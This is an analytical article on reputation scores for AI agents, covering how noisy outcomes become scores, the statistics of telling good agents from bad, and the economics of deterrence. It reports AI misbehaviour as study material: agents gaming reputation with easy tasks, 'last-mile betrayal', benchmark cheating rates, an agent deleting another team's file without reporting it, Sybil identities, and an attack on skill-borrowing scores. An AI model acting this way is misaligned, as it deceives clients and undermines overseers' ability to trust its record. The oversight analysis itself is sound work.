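# Reputation scores for AI agents built from noisy interaction outcomes

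## Reputation scores for AI agents and the outcomes they are built from

A reputation score is a number that summarises how an AI agent's past interactions turned out, so that others can predict its future behaviour. An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that plans and takes actions such as buying goods, calling other software or writing code. Companies increasingly deploy agents that deal with other people's agents, often with no shared history. Online marketplaces faced the same problem in the 1990s. eBay let buyers and sellers rate each other and showed everyone the totals. Nearly every marketplace since has adopted some version of this system, and several research groups now propose it for AI agents.

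Suppose a client's agent must choose between two unfamiliar agents to audit the security of a smart contract, a program that holds and moves money on a blockchain, for a financial service that handles $10 million. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the candidates these records. Agent Alpha has done 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, confirmed by automated tests, and ten security tasks checked only by automated scanners. Agent Beta is newer, with 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, and human experts reviewed the audits. Beta's overall success rate is about 87%, so a hiring agent that sees only one number per candidate will pick Alpha, even though Beta has more security experience and its audits were reviewed by experts.

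Nobody in this example lied or faked a rating. The trouble came in on the way from the work to the number.

### From an interaction to a decision

An outcome affects someone's choice through five steps: the interaction, an outcome signal, a stored record, an aggregate and a decision. Each step can introduce error.

An agent's harm rate is the share of its interactions in which it actually does harm or cheats. When two agents have different harm rates, the one with the lower rate is the good agent and the other is the bad agent, regardless of their motives. Nobody observes a harm rate directly, and an agent's actual interactions are a poor sample of those it might have. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They also raise the opposite problem, in which a trustworthy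 agent is blamed for carrying out a user's malicious orders.

The outcome signal is whatever someone records after an interaction, such as a rating, a complaint, a test result or a repeat purchase. Two rates describe its quality. The detection rate, *d*, is the chance that a harmful interaction produces a bad signal, and the false-complaint rate, *f*, is the chance that a harmless one does. An agent with harm rate *h* therefore receives a bad signal with probability *hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*.

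Suppose a good agent causes harm in 1% of interactions and a bad agent in 5%. Raters report half of the harmful interactions and also complain about 2% of the harmless ones. The good agent then receives complaints in about 2.5% of its interactions and the bad agent in 4.4%. The bad agent causes harm five times as often but receives complaints less than twice as often, and four in five complaints against the good agent are false.

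The values of *d* and *f* depend on who checks the work and how. A client can look only at the finished result or follow the intermediate steps, which takes more work. Checking only the result is nearly useless for some tasks. For example, an audit that missed a vulnerability looks the same at delivery as an audit of clean code. More thorough checks also make mistakes. Chishti and colleagues note that expert reviewers disagree and that automated tools raise false alarms, so *f* stays above zero even when every rater is honest.

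Someone then has to store the signal, and many signals are never stored. An eBay buyer has sixty days to leave feedback. Tadelis reports in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms* that about 65% of buyers did so in 2016, down from more than 80% in the site's early days. The Chinese marketplace Taobao fills some of the gaps by entering a positive rating when the seller has praised the buyer and the buyer leaves no feedback. Tadelis doubts that a missing rating means the buyer was satisfied.

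A common proposal for AI agents is to keep their records in a ledger that nobody can alter afterwards. This stops an agent from rewriting its history, but it also preserves any false entries. Delegation is another source of error, because if agent B passes part of a job to agent C, the client may receive only B's signed summary of how C performed. The record on C is then only as reliable as B's checking.

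Aggregation turns the record into a score, and the choice of formula can change who ranks higher. eBay shows a feedback score, which is positive ratings minus negative ones, and a percentage, which is the share of positives among the positive and negative ratings from the past twelve months. A seller with 1,000 positives and 100 negatives in a year gains 900 points and shows 91%, while a seller with 500 positives and no negatives gains 500 points and shows 100%. Chishti and colleagues propose keeping a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work and giving more weight to recent outcomes and stricter checks. In their example, this correctly puts Beta ahead for the audit, but separating the records leaves less evidence for each score, and Beta's now rests on thirty outcomes.

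In the last step, a client uses the score to decide whether to hire the agent. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, which is an agent's public history, from trust, which is a private threshold that each client sets for a given job. The same score can be high enough for translating a menu but too low for moving money. Hiring decisions also affect later scores, because an agent that nobody hires produces no new outcomes and cannot repair its score. Agents in good standing attract more work, and so more ratings, whatever their underlying quality. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls this loop reputation capture.

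### Measuring how well a score works

Suppose a platform flags every agent whose score falls below some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of bad agents that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good agents that it flags. The share of flagged agents that are bad depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of bad agents in the population. If 20 of 1,000 agents are bad, the base rate is 2%. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, the platform flags 16 bad agents and 49 good ones, so about three quarters of the flagged agents are good.

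Both rates rise as the threshold gets stricter, so comparing two scoring methods at a single threshold can mislead. Medical statisticians have the same problem with diagnostic tests and use the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* describes it as the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. For reputation scores, where a low score is the warning, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad agent scores below a randomly chosen good one. Suppose three good agents score 99, 97 and 90 and two bad agents score 95 and 88. The bad agent scores lower in five of the six possible good-bad pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

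AUC leaves out the base rate. It also averages over thresholds that no platform would choose, such as one that flags half of all good agents. Medical researchers therefore sometimes compute only the part of the area within the range of false positive rates that a clinic could accept, as *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains.

### Sorting agents and deterring misconduct

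A reputation score can help with sorting, which means telling good agents from bad ones. It can also help with deterrence by giving an agent's principal, the person or organisation that controls the agent, a reason to prevent misconduct, because a bad record reduces future business. Economists say that sorting addresses hidden information, where the buyer does not know what type of seller this is, and that deterrence addresses hidden action, where the buyer cannot see what the seller does.

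Tadelis describes a simple game in which a buyer pays $15 in advance for a good they value at $25, and shipping costs the seller $5. Honest sellers always ship, while opportunistic sellers ship only when doing so is profitable. In a one-off sale, an opportunistic seller won't ship, so a buyer who believes the seller is honest with probability *p* expects to gain 10*p* − 15(1 − *p*) dollars. Buying makes sense only if *p* is at least 60%.

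Now suppose the same buyer and seller meet again a month later. If opportunists always cheat, the first sale exposes them, and the buyer can return to an honest seller and avoid a cheat. The record helps here only by distinguishing honest sellers from opportunists. A buyer who values both months equally should then take the risk whenever *p* is at least 3/7, or about 43%.

However, an opportunistic seller who looks ahead can do better by shipping first and cheating later. Cheating immediately brings $15 and ends the relationship, while shipping first brings $10 now and another $15 from cheating next month. Shipping first is better if the seller values a dollar next month at a third of a dollar today or more. The threat of a bad record then deters cheating in the first month, but honest and opportunistic sellers reach the second month with identical clean records, so the record doesn't help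 the buyer tell them apart.

*Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* studies a market in which everyone already knows the sellers' costs and abilities, so the reputation score isn't needed to sort sellers and serves only to induce effort.

Which job matters more is less clear for AI agents than for human sellers. Reid and colleagues observe that an AI agent faces no real consequences for breaking an organisation's standards of conduct. Deterrence therefore mostly has to work on the principal, who loses income when the score drops and can rewrite the instructions, change the model or withdraw the agent. An agent that plans ahead might respond to the score itself, though perhaps as the opportunistic seller does. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust over time and defects when the stakes are highest.

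### How agents differ from human sellers

An AI agent's reputation score attaches to an identity, meaning an account, key or registry entry, and the agent behind that identity can change. Reid and colleagues break an agent down into a model, a harness that turns the model's output into actions and feeds back the results, and a scaffold of tools, memory and other services. The principal can replace any of these at short notice and keep the identity, or transfer the identity to a new owner. A buyer therefore can't assume that the agent that earned a score will do the next job, as they usually can with a human seller. According to *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), older reputation systems for computer networks, such as EigenTrust, assume fairly stable participants and do not directly address replacement of the code behind them.

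There is no obviously right way for a registry to treat an agent's score when the agent is updated. If the registry resets the score at every update, it will rarely hold a long record, because developers update agents all the time. If it never resets the score, a principal can earn a good one with a careful, expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem for certificates and leaves open when an issuer should revoke them, since claims about an agent's behaviour can go out of date as it operates.

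Another problem is that agents running on the same model share its flaws. If a hundred auditing agents run on a model that overlooks a certain kind of bug, their hundred clean records are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred. Chan and colleagues define an instance as a model running for a particular user with its own history, tools and memory, and they argue that instances of one model may behave differently enough to deserve different treatment. Outcomes from old instances could still help predict how a new one will behave, but using them requires knowing which agents share a model, and a company often cannot see which models its counterparties use.

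Software can also produce identities in bulk. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a type of identifier for disposable agents that anyone can derive from a cryptographic key without registering. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or almost ninety agents per known principal. A principal with a bad record can return under a fresh identity (whitewashing) or run many identities that pose as independent parties and praise one another (Sybil identities). The newcomer score, meaning the treatment that an identity with no record receives, is therefore important. Reputation needs stable identities, and *Tempting the Agent* (2026) bases an economic analysis on their absence.

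Even when everyone agrees that an agent did harm, they may be unable to trace the agent to its principal. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) identifies this missing link between harmful behaviour and the operator responsible, in both accidents and deliberate abuse.

### Reputation as a means of oversight

Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, and Tomašev and colleagues (2025) expect that real-time human oversight will often be impossible. A score lets an overseer focus limited attention on the agents most likely to need it.

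An early proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024), suggests attaching IDs to individual instances, down to a single chat session, so that other parties can look up what they need to decide whether and how to engage. The later work on infrastructure adds that IDs can improve safety, because restricting whom an agent can deal with also restricts the damage it can do. It leaves open whether IDs need a registry, a shared public record of agents and of feedback about them, or a reviewing system.

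*Virtual Agent Economies* describes reputation as a portfolio of signed credentials. A marketplace might certify that a seller's agent completed a transaction, and the agent would store the certificate. A later buyer's agent could check the signature and accept the certificate if it trusts that marketplace. Regulators could revoke credentials and expel agents that break the rules, and automated oversight agents would help police the volume of transactions. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that the contracts for ERC-8004, a registry standard for agents, have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026.

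In their 2026 paper on delegation, Tomašev and colleagues tie an agent's freedom of action to its reputation score, an arrangement they call graduated authority. Agents with little trust face mandatory oversight and caps on transaction value, while agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. A sudden fall in the score would automatically cancel an agent's access rights. Part of the appeal is that clients can spend less on monitoring agents they trust.

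Clients can save on monitoring by relaxing their checks on high-scoring agents, but monitoring also supplies the outcome signals used to compute the score. Relaxed checks lower the detection rate for those agents, so a good agent that turns bad after an update could keep its score for some time. Random checks that ignore the score would limit this problem but reduce the saving.

Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government in August 2026, list reputation among the controls against deceptive bargaining between agents, provided identities persist. In open networks with no governing authority, they advise companies to treat any counterparty as a possible adversary, however cooperative it first appears. A reputation system for such networks would have to resist Sybil identities. It would also have to reward negative reports, because language models that summarise feedback tend to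 overweight praise. They found no deployed system that did either.

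## Statistical theory: how many outcomes it takes to tell good agents from bad

An agent's bad-signal rate, *q* = *dh* + *f*(1 − *h*), can be rewritten as *q* = *f* + (*d* − *f*)*h*. Even an agent that never does harm gets bad signals at the false-complaint rate *f*, and each extra percentage point of harm adds only *d* − *f* points. The gap between two agents' bad-signal rates is therefore *d* − *f* times the gap between their harm rates.

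For the two agents in the previous section's example, a four-point gap in harm shrinks to a 1.9-point gap in complaints. If raters complain at random, *d* equals *f*, so the gap in complaints is zero and no amount of data will distinguish the agents. The gap can even be negative, because an honest auditor who finds embarrassing bugs might draw more complaints than a lazy one who finds none.

### The Beta score

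The standard way to turn good and bad outcomes into a score comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. Before any evidence, it treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones, Bayes' theorem gives a bell-like curve over the possible rates, called a Beta distribution, and the score is the mean of that curve:

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

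The score is the share of good outcomes after adding one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one to every agent's record. An agent with no outcomes yet scores 0.5. After seven good outcomes and one bad one, it scores 8/10, or 0.8. A bad ninth outcome lowers the score to 8/11, or 0.73, and a good one raises it to 9/11, or 0.82.

An agent with 799 good outcomes and 199 bad ones also scores 0.8, but its curve is much narrower, with a standard deviation of about 0.013 instead of 0.12. A platform that publishes only the mean omits this difference, which a client choosing between the two agents would surely want to know.

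Jøsang and Ismail also give more weight to feedback from raters with good reputations. Under their formula, a single positive report counts as 0.625 of an outcome if the rater's own record is five positives and no negatives. A report from a rater with no record counts as zero. This makes it harder to inflate a score with new accounts, but it also ignores reports from new clients who were cheated, which lowers *d*. Their system assumes that no agent can change its identity.

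The score predicts signals, which may not reflect conduct well. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five language-model agents negotiate twenty games in a row, one of which was secretly trying to prevent any agreement. After each game, the agents listed good and bad behaviour by their counterparts, and the Beta formula turned the lists into scores. In the main setting, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in about 90% to 95% of assessments. But that score was still 0.42 to 0.51, because the agents reported much less bad behaviour by the saboteur than good behaviour by everyone else. A stranger who saw only the saboteur's score could have mistaken it for a newcomer's.

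### Sample sizes

Suppose a platform knows that good agents get bad signals at rate *q*₁ and bad agents at the higher rate *q*₂. The platform observes *n* outcomes from one agent and flags the agent if the share of bad signals exceeds a threshold. How large must *n* be for the platform to flag only 5% of good agents and miss only 5% of bad ones?

Over *n* outcomes, an agent's observed share of bad signals scatters around its true rate *q* with a standard deviation of √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). The normal approximation treats this scatter as a bell curve, so 95% of good agents fall below *q*₁ plus 1.645 standard deviations, and 95% of bad agents fall above *q*₂ minus 1.645 of theirs. The threshold goes where these two limits meet. Solving for *n* gives:

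*n* ≈ [1.645 × (√(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)) + √(*q*₂(1 − *q*₂))) / (*q*₂ − *q*₁)]²

Telling a good agent from a bad one takes about 20 outcomes if their bad-signal rates are 5% and 30%, and about 1,500 if the rates are 5% and 7%. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the rates, so a gap 12.5 times smaller would by itself multiply it by 156. The actual increase is about 76-fold because outcomes vary less at a 7% rate than at a 30% rate.

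The approximation slightly underestimates how many outcomes are needed when records are short. If the platform flagged every agent with three or more bad signals in 20 outcomes, it would flag 7.5% of good agents and miss 3.5% of bad ones, based on exact binomial probabilities. Getting both error rates under 5% takes 24 outcomes.

These are also best-case numbers because they assume that the platform knows both rates beforehand. A client who has only two agents' records needs about 3,000 outcomes from each to tell which agent is worse when their rates are 5% and 7%. The formula also assumes that outcomes are independent, but real outcomes cluster because one difficult client may file ten complaints and agents built on the same model fail on the same tasks.

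### Stopping early and noticing changes

A platform can use Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, to stop as soon as the evidence is decisive instead of waiting for a fixed number of outcomes. The test keeps a running total, and each outcome adds the logarithm of how much likelier it is from a bad agent than from a good one. If good agents produce bad signals 5% of the time and bad agents 7%, a bad signal adds ln(0.07/0.05), or 0.336, and a good signal subtracts 0.021. For a 5% error rate in each direction, the test flags the agent when the total reaches ln 19, or about 2.94, and clears it at −2.94.

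An agent with a perfect run passes the test after 139 outcomes, and each bad signal takes about 16 good ones to cancel. On average, the test needs about 780 outcomes for a good agent and 700 for a bad one, roughly half the fixed sample. For an agent whose true rate is 6%, midway between the good and bad agents' rates, it needs about 1,200 on average.

The saving depends on using Wald's limits. Because reputation scores are usually live, a platform may instead check an ordinary average after every outcome and flag the agent the first time it falls below a threshold. This will flag far more than 5% of good agents, even if the threshold was right for a single check, because each check is another chance for bad luck to push the average too low.

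Wald's test assumes that the agent stays the same. To detect a good agent turning bad, perhaps after an update, a better tool is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for factory quality control. It adds the same amounts as Wald's test but resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, so an agent can't build up credit that hides later misconduct. CUSUM raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

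With a limit of 5, CUSUM raises a false alarm less than once in 40,000 outcomes on average for an agent that stays at 5%, and it takes about 1,100 outcomes to detect a switch from 5% to 7%. A plain average would barely show the switch by then. If the agent had 5,000 outcomes at 5% beforehand, its lifetime rate would have risen to just 5.4%. Even with CUSUM, though, clients deal with the worse agent for all 1,100 outcomes before the switch is detected.

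### Two models from a cheating benchmark

One indication of how much real agents differ comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for both of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

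If these two figures are the harm rates of a good agent and a bad one, an observer who catches every cheat and never raises a false alarm needs about 200 runs to tell them apart (exact probabilities give about 220). If clients instead notice only a fifth of the cheating and complain about 2% of honest work, they report 2.14% of the good agent's runs as bad and 2.74% of the bad agent's. The 3.3-point gap in harm rates shrinks to a 0.6-point gap in reports, and telling the agents apart takes about 7,300 outcomes.

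| Detection rate | False-complaint rate | Bad signals, good agent | Bad signals, bad agent | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.80% | 4.10% | about 200 |
| 100% | 2% | 2.78% | 6.02% | about 420 |
| 20% | 0% | 0.16% | 0.82% | about 1,050 |
| 20% | 2% | 2.14% | 2.74% | about 7,300 |

False complaints alone double the requirement and missed cheating alone multiplies it by five, but together they multiply it by about 35. This is because a few false complaints matter little when clients detect most cheating, but outnumber the true ones when clients detect little of it. Wald's test would reduce the average to between 3,400 and 3,700 outcomes. An agent that does ten jobs a day would still take about a year to produce that many, and two years to produce 7,300. Gray Swan lists five new models for 10 to 18 November 2026 alone, so the agent will probably be running on a different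 model by then.

I doubt anyone knows whether a detection rate of 20% is too pessimistic, but some cheating is hard for a client to see. Faisal describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The person who asked for the space got it and would probably leave a good rating, while the harmed team may not know which agent to complain about.

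Professional testers also miss some cheating. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute describes a language-model monitor that looks for cheating by reading an agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had found by hand, but it still treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. A client who sees only the finished work has much less information for detecting cheating.

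The calculation assumes that both agents face the same false-complaint rate. If the good agent serves fussier clients, who complain about 2.6% of honest work instead of 2%, its bad-signal rate rises to 2.74%, the same as the bad agent's, and collecting more outcomes cannot tell the two apart. To correct for this, a platform has to measure *d* and *f* separately for different groups of clients, for example by having experts recheck a random sample of jobs.

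The benchmark has a similar shortage of data. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. If this is the usual 95% interval, its width corresponds to about 140 independent runs, fewer than the 200 needed with perfect observation.

### Rare harm

Some agents may cause severe harm, but very rarely. If an agent does harm once in 10,000 interactions on average, the chance that it gets through 1,000 interactions without an incident is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. Even an accurate record of 1,000 harmless interactions therefore does little to distinguish this agent from a perfectly safe one.

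After 1,000 good outcomes, the Beta score is 1,001/1,002, which implies a harm rate of about 0.1%. That is ten times this agent's true rate, and the safe agent's true rate is zero. The estimate depends more on the imaginary bad outcome built into the formula than on either agent's behavior. To rule out a harm rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, an overseer needs about 30,000 clean outcomes with perfect detection. If clients notice only a fifth of the harm, the overseer needs about 150,000, even with no false complaints.

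Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, so that an agent can't earn a high score from trivial ones. That seems sensible against an agent that behaves well on small jobs and cheats on large ones. But if a $10,000 job counts a thousand times as much as a $10 job, the formula treats one observation as a thousand and greatly understates the uncertainty in the score. For rare, severe harm, I think overseers have to rely mostly on deliberate testing and on limiting what an agent can do.

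### Forgetting old outcomes

Since agents change, many reputation systems give old outcomes less weight. Jøsang and Ismail multiply all earlier counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 each time a new outcome arrives. With a factor of 0.99, the latest outcome has a weight of 1, the one before it has a weight of 0.99, and an outcome loses half its weight after 69 newer ones.

ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, show how strongly forgetting affects a score. Suppose an agent has five good outcomes and then a bad one. Without forgetting, its Beta score falls from 0.86 to 0.75. With a decay factor of 0.5, it falls from 0.75 to just under 0.5, so the single failure slightly outweighs the five successes.

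Forgetting old outcomes limits how much evidence a score can reflect. With a forgetting factor of λ, the weights add up to at most 1/(1 − λ), however long the record grows. That is equivalent to 100 outcomes when λ is 0.99 and ten when λ is 0.9, so even a flawless agent can never score above 101/102 or 11/12, respectively.

A ceiling of 100 is far below the 1,500 outcomes needed to separate bad-signal rates of 5% and 7%. An average with these fading weights is about as steady as a plain average of 200 outcomes, but that is still too few. Even at the best threshold, a platform would misjudge roughly 28% of agents of each kind. For the two models in the cheating example, with poor detection and false complaints, it would misjudge about 39%, which isn't much better than flipping a coin. These error rates will never improve, because the system discards old evidence as fast as new evidence comes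 in.

Forgetting old outcomes works better when an agent's behaviour swings widely. ElSalamouny and colleagues model an agent that switches between hidden states. In one example, it usually succeeds but has a 1% chance per interaction of moving into a state where it fails 95% of the time. A handful of recent outcomes is enough to detect this change, and older ones make it harder to see. If the agent never changes, any forgetting wastes data.

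The right discount factor depends on how long an agent's behaviour stays the same. One earlier proposal sets it to 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is roughly the number of interactions over which behaviour is stable, but ElSalamouny and colleagues point out that the proposal includes no way to estimate *m*. For AI agents, a registry could get some of this information by requiring principals to declare updates, and then discount old outcomes when the agent changes rather than at a guessed constant rate. However, principals would have a motive not to declare changes that make their agents cheaper and worse.

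### Separate scores for separate skills

Splitting a record by type of work also leaves less evidence for each score. An agent with 1,500 outcomes spread evenly over seven skills has about 214 per skill, which is plenty to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 30% but far too few to distinguish 5% from 7%.

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study a compromise in which each skill has its own score, but outcomes at related skills also count toward it. They estimate an agent's competence at a skill with a weighted average of its outcomes. Outcomes at that skill get full weight, those at related skills get a smaller weight β, and those at unrelated skills get none. For example, if an agent has succeeded in one of two tasks with Splitwise, a bill-sharing app, and in 18 of 20 with the payment app Venmo, then with β at 0.1 its Splitwise estimate is (1 + 0.1 × 18)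 / (2 + 0.1 × 20), or 0.7, compared with 0.5 from the two Splitwise outcomes alone.

Xia and Wang simulate 12 agents with different strengths competing for tasks in four skills. They measure regret, which is how much less competent the chosen agent is than the best available one. With a single outcome per skill, borrowing evidence from other skills reduces average regret from 0.176 to 0.107. The advantage shrinks as direct evidence accumulates. When the skills are unrelated, borrowing at a fixed rate makes choices slightly worse, so they also test a version that estimates from the data how closely the skills are related.

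They then look at public results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with everyday apps and a program checks the result. Each agent did 168 tasks, an average of 24 for each of seven apps. Always using the best agent overall gives a mean score of 0.743 and completes 48.8% of tasks. Using the best agent for each app raises these figures to 0.784 and 54.2%. Picking the best agent for every task would give a mean score of 0.933, so separate scores for each app capture about a fifth of the possible gain.

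I suspect that even this gain of 0.041 is too high. As Xia and Wang describe the method, they choose the best agent for each app and measure its performance on the same runs. The winner in each app is partly the luckiest agent, so the comparison would show some gain even if all 14 agents were equally good at everything. Luck matters more when there are fewer runs, and the results fit this pattern. The gain is 0.059 to 0.089 when they split the tasks by difficulty and have only 9 to 12 runs per agent and app, but 0.010 on a harder set of tasks with about 48 runs per agent and app. Xia and Wang explain the differences by how strongly the skills correlate, which may also be true. Choosing agents on half of the runs and scoring them on the other half would help show how much of the gain is luck.

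Attackers can also exploit borrowing. Xia and Wang consider an agent that is perfect at note-taking tasks, which are easy, and has never tried a phone task. The two skills correlate at 0.86 in the honest data, so the system uses the agent's note-taking scores to estimate its phone skill. If the agent has *B* note-taking outcomes with an average score of 1, its phone estimate is β*B* / (β*B*), which is 1 whatever the values of β and *B*. One successful note-taking task is therefore enough for the agent to be chosen for phone tasks over every honest agent. Regret rises from 0 to 0.94, where 1 is the worst possible. Limiting how many easy tasks count, or making β smaller, doesn't help, because both *B* and β cancel out of the estimate.

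But the weights cancel only because this formula has no starting evidence. If it included the Beta score's two imaginary outcomes, one note-taking success would bring the phone estimate to 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, and the attacker would need dozens of successes to overtake a good phone agent. That would still be easy for software, but no longer nearly effortless, and a limit on easy outcomes would start to work.

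Xia and Wang propose allowing no borrowing until an agent has at least one direct outcome at the skill in question, which reduces the regret from the attack to 0. An attacker can get around this rule by attempting one phone task and failing, but then needs 64 note-taking successes to win the phone work. After two or more failures, even 64 aren't enough. Learning the correlations between skills from the data doesn't stop the attack, because the skills really are related and the estimate still borrows between them.

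The remedy disadvantages honest agents because it forbids borrowing when an agent has no direct record, which is when borrowing is most useful. An agent with hundreds of good Venmo outcomes would start with no record at Splitwise, and someone would have to hire it once without evidence. Xia and Wang also work only with outcomes that a program can verify, so *d* is close to 1 and *f* is close to 0. If clients rated the outcomes instead, missed harm and false complaints would add noise to each of those short records.

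## Economic theory: when a noisy score deters misconduct

A reputation score can deter cheating even when the record is too short to distinguish good agents from bad ones. It works if an agent would gain less by cheating on the next job than it would lose, on average, in later business.

Suppose an agent earns $40 on an honest job and $50 if it cheats. Clients record a bad signal after 5% of honest jobs and 30% of dishonest ones. Cheating adds 25 percentage points to the chance of a bad signal, so each bad signal has to cost the agent at least $40 in later business to offset the extra $10. Because honest agents also get bad signals on 5% of jobs, a $40 penalty costs them an average of $2 per job.

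When a score deters all cheating, every bad signal is a false alarm. Clients could work this out, but they still have to punish the agent after a bad signal, because an agent that expected forgiveness would cheat.

### The cost of punishing honest agents

Let *g* be the gain from cheating, *p* the chance of a bad signal after an honest job, and *L* how many times likelier a bad signal is after cheating. If a bad signal costs the agent *P* in future business, deterrence requires:

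(*L* − 1)*pP* ≥ *g*

An honest agent loses *pP* per job on average, which is at least *g*/(*L* − 1). This result comes from *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991), which studies partners who have only noisy information about each other's effort.

In the example, *L* is 6 and the loss is 0.2*g*. If dishonest jobs drew bad signals only 7% of the time, *L* would be 1.4 and the loss 2.5*g*. A bad signal would then have to cost the agent $500, and an honest agent would lose $25 of its $40 per job. If honest jobs paid less than $25, future business would be worth nothing to the agent, so deterrence would be impossible.

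When a job is either harmless or harmful, *L* is the detection rate divided by the false-complaint rate, or *d*/*f*. If clients notice a fifth of cheating and complain about 2% of honest work, *L* is 10, and deterring cheating makes an honest agent lose 0.11*g* per job. But most jobs may offer no chance to cheat. If only 4% do, an agent that takes every chance gains an average of 0.04*g* per job, while an honest agent still risks a false complaint on every job and loses almost three times that amount.

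The formula also assumes that the agent has enough future business to lose. If *L* is 1.4 and the principal will retire the agent after ten more jobs, the agent has at most $400 at stake, less than the $500 needed. The formula also includes only the agent's loss. In a partnership, both sides suffer when cooperation breaks down, but in a market the client may hire an equally good agent instead.

Pearce and colleagues distinguish between lower interest rates, shorter periods between decisions, and faster reporting, which all have the same effect when everyone can see each other's actions. With noisy signals, slower reporting can help. Suppose a platform reveals ratings only after every second job and punishes the agent only if both were bad. With *L* at 6, an honest agent's expected loss falls from $2 to $1 per job because one threat of punishment now covers two jobs. But the punishment happens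 so rarely that it must grow from $40 to $800. The agent also mustn't learn its first rating early, because after a good one it could cheat safely on the second job.

### Binary feedback in online trading

Dellarocas (2003) applies this reasoning to a site like eBay in *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*. A seller auctions one item per period, collects the money, and then decides whether to make an effort that costs *c*. The item turns out bad with probability α if the seller makes the effort and with a higher probability β otherwise. Buyers rate it positive or negative, and the site shows roughly how many of the last *N* ratings were negative.

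In the best equilibrium, a seller with no negatives always makes the effort, and one with more negatives makes it less often. Buyers expect this, so they bid less when a seller has more negatives, and these lower bids are the punishment. The seller's average loss from noise is α*c*/(β − α), which is *g*/(*L* − 1) again, with *g* = *c* and *L* = β/α.

The loss does not depend on *N*, so a site that shows only the latest rating can deter cheating as well as one that shows the whole history. Distinguishing similar agents takes thousands of outcomes, but the score in this model only has to induce effort. The later article *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* reaches the same conclusion about the length of the history.

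Wrong ratings do more damage than missing ratings if the site counts missing ratings as positive. With α at 1% and β at 99%, the loss is about 1% of *c*, but it rises to 6.7% if buyers give the wrong rating 5% of the time. When half of dissatisfied buyers stay silent, the α and β measured from ratings both halve, so *L* and the smallest possible loss stay the same. However, the seller needs a larger profit margin, because each remaining negative rating has to cost more.

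The required margin between an item's value and the cost of effort can be large. Suppose cheating always produces a worthless item and effort always produces a good one, but buyers complain about 30% of the bad items and 5% of the good ones. By Dellarocas's formulas, the seller can be induced to make an effort only if buyers value a good item at no less than 1.2 times the cost of effort. If they complain about only 7% of bad items, the minimum rises to 3.5 times. For a simple count of negative ratings to achieve the best equilibrium, even with a very patient seller, the value must exceed about 4 times the cost in the first case and about 50 times in the second.

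Dellarocas calculates that, if half of buyers leave ratings, 0.98% of ratings would be negative, close to the figure of under 1% observed on eBay at the time. So few negative ratings could mean that the system deters cheating well, but Dellarocas acknowledges that they could also mean buyers fear retaliation from sellers. Ratings can also fail to deter cheating in the model. If buyers expect the seller to cheat regardless of the ratings, good ratings bring no extra business, so cheating is the seller's best choice.

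### Why reputations fade

So far, clients have known what the agent wants. Now suppose they think it might be committed to honesty, meaning that it would never cheat, even when it would gain by cheating. A strategic agent can imitate a committed one. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) gives an example in which an agent earns 2 per period by dealing honestly with a trusting client and 3 by cheating. If everyone knows that the agent is strategic and *L* is 6, it can average at most 1.8. If clients think there is even a small chance that it is committed, a patient enough strategic agent can expect nearly 2.

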